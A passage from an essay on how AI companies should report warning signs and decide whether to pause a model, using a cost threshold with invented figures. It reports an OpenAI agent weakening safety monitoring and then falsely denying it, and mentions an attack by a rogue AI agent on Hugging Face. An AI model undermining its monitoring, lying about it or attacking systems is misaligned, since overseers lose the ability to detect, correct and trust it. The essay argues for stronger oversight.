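A threshold is useful only if warning signs are reported to someone with the authority to act. A shared log might have brought together what separate groups at OpenAI saw between May and July, particularly if staff could record an odd observation without having to call it misalignment.

The accidents suggest how a channel for raising concerns should work. A confident answer from inside the team settled the trainee's question on the Deepwater Horizon, so concerns should also go to someone outside the team. Babcock & Wilcox did not act on its engineer's memo, so whoever receives a concern should have to answer it by a deadline. Staff who raise a concern should say what they want done. These suggestions come from other industries, and AI companies may find that a channel open to every odd observation brings in more reports than reviewers can handle,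 as in an alarm flood.

Reporting to governments is less disruptive than slowing down or terminating a model, so it can have a much lower threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future incidents. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, Hugging Face's chief executive wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, but did not endorse a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security slow down or terminate a model during a loss of control. A duty to report attacks would not have covered the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the break-in.

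### One sign under two sets of assumptions

In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Suppose OpenAI could stop using that model for two weeks while researchers tested the possible explanations. The threshold for pausing is again F ÷ (F + M). All the figures below are invented. They assume that the sign is five times as likely from a dangerously misaligned model as from one that is merely over-persistent or confused:

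| | Sceptical assumptions | Worried assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of dangerous misalignment before the sign | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 49 |
| Probability after the sign | 0.05% | 9% |
| Cost of the pause (F) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss that the pause would prevent (M) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Threshold for pausing | 2% | 0.02% |
| Better choice | Continue | Pause |

The two sides agree about the strength of the evidence but reach opposite decisions. Not pausing is the better choice only if the sceptics are right about both the probability and the loss. Pausing is better if the probability is their 0.05% but the loss is the larger one, or if the probability is 9% and the loss is the smaller one.

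That conclusion depends on how likely the pause is to expose the problem. If two weeks of tests had only a one in ten chance of doing so, M would fall to a tenth of its value, and the thresholds would rise to about 17% and 0.2%. The worried side should still pause, but now only if its estimates of both the probability and the loss are right. Better experiments could therefore change the decision as much as a better estimate of the danger could.

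Cheaper responses avoid much of this disagreement. If OpenAI could prevent agents from changing their own monitoring for $10,000, and this would avert the $1 billion loss, the threshold would be 0.001%. Even the sceptics' estimate is 50 times higher. But the fix wouldn't explain the agent's behaviour, just as repairing the server in July didn't, so it would be a poor substitute for the tests.

The calculation also includes everyone's losses. A company that expected to bear only 1% of the $1 billion would put M at $10 million, which raises its threshold for the two-week pause from 2% to 67%. It could therefore read the warning sign correctly and still continue when the potential losses to others mean it should stop.
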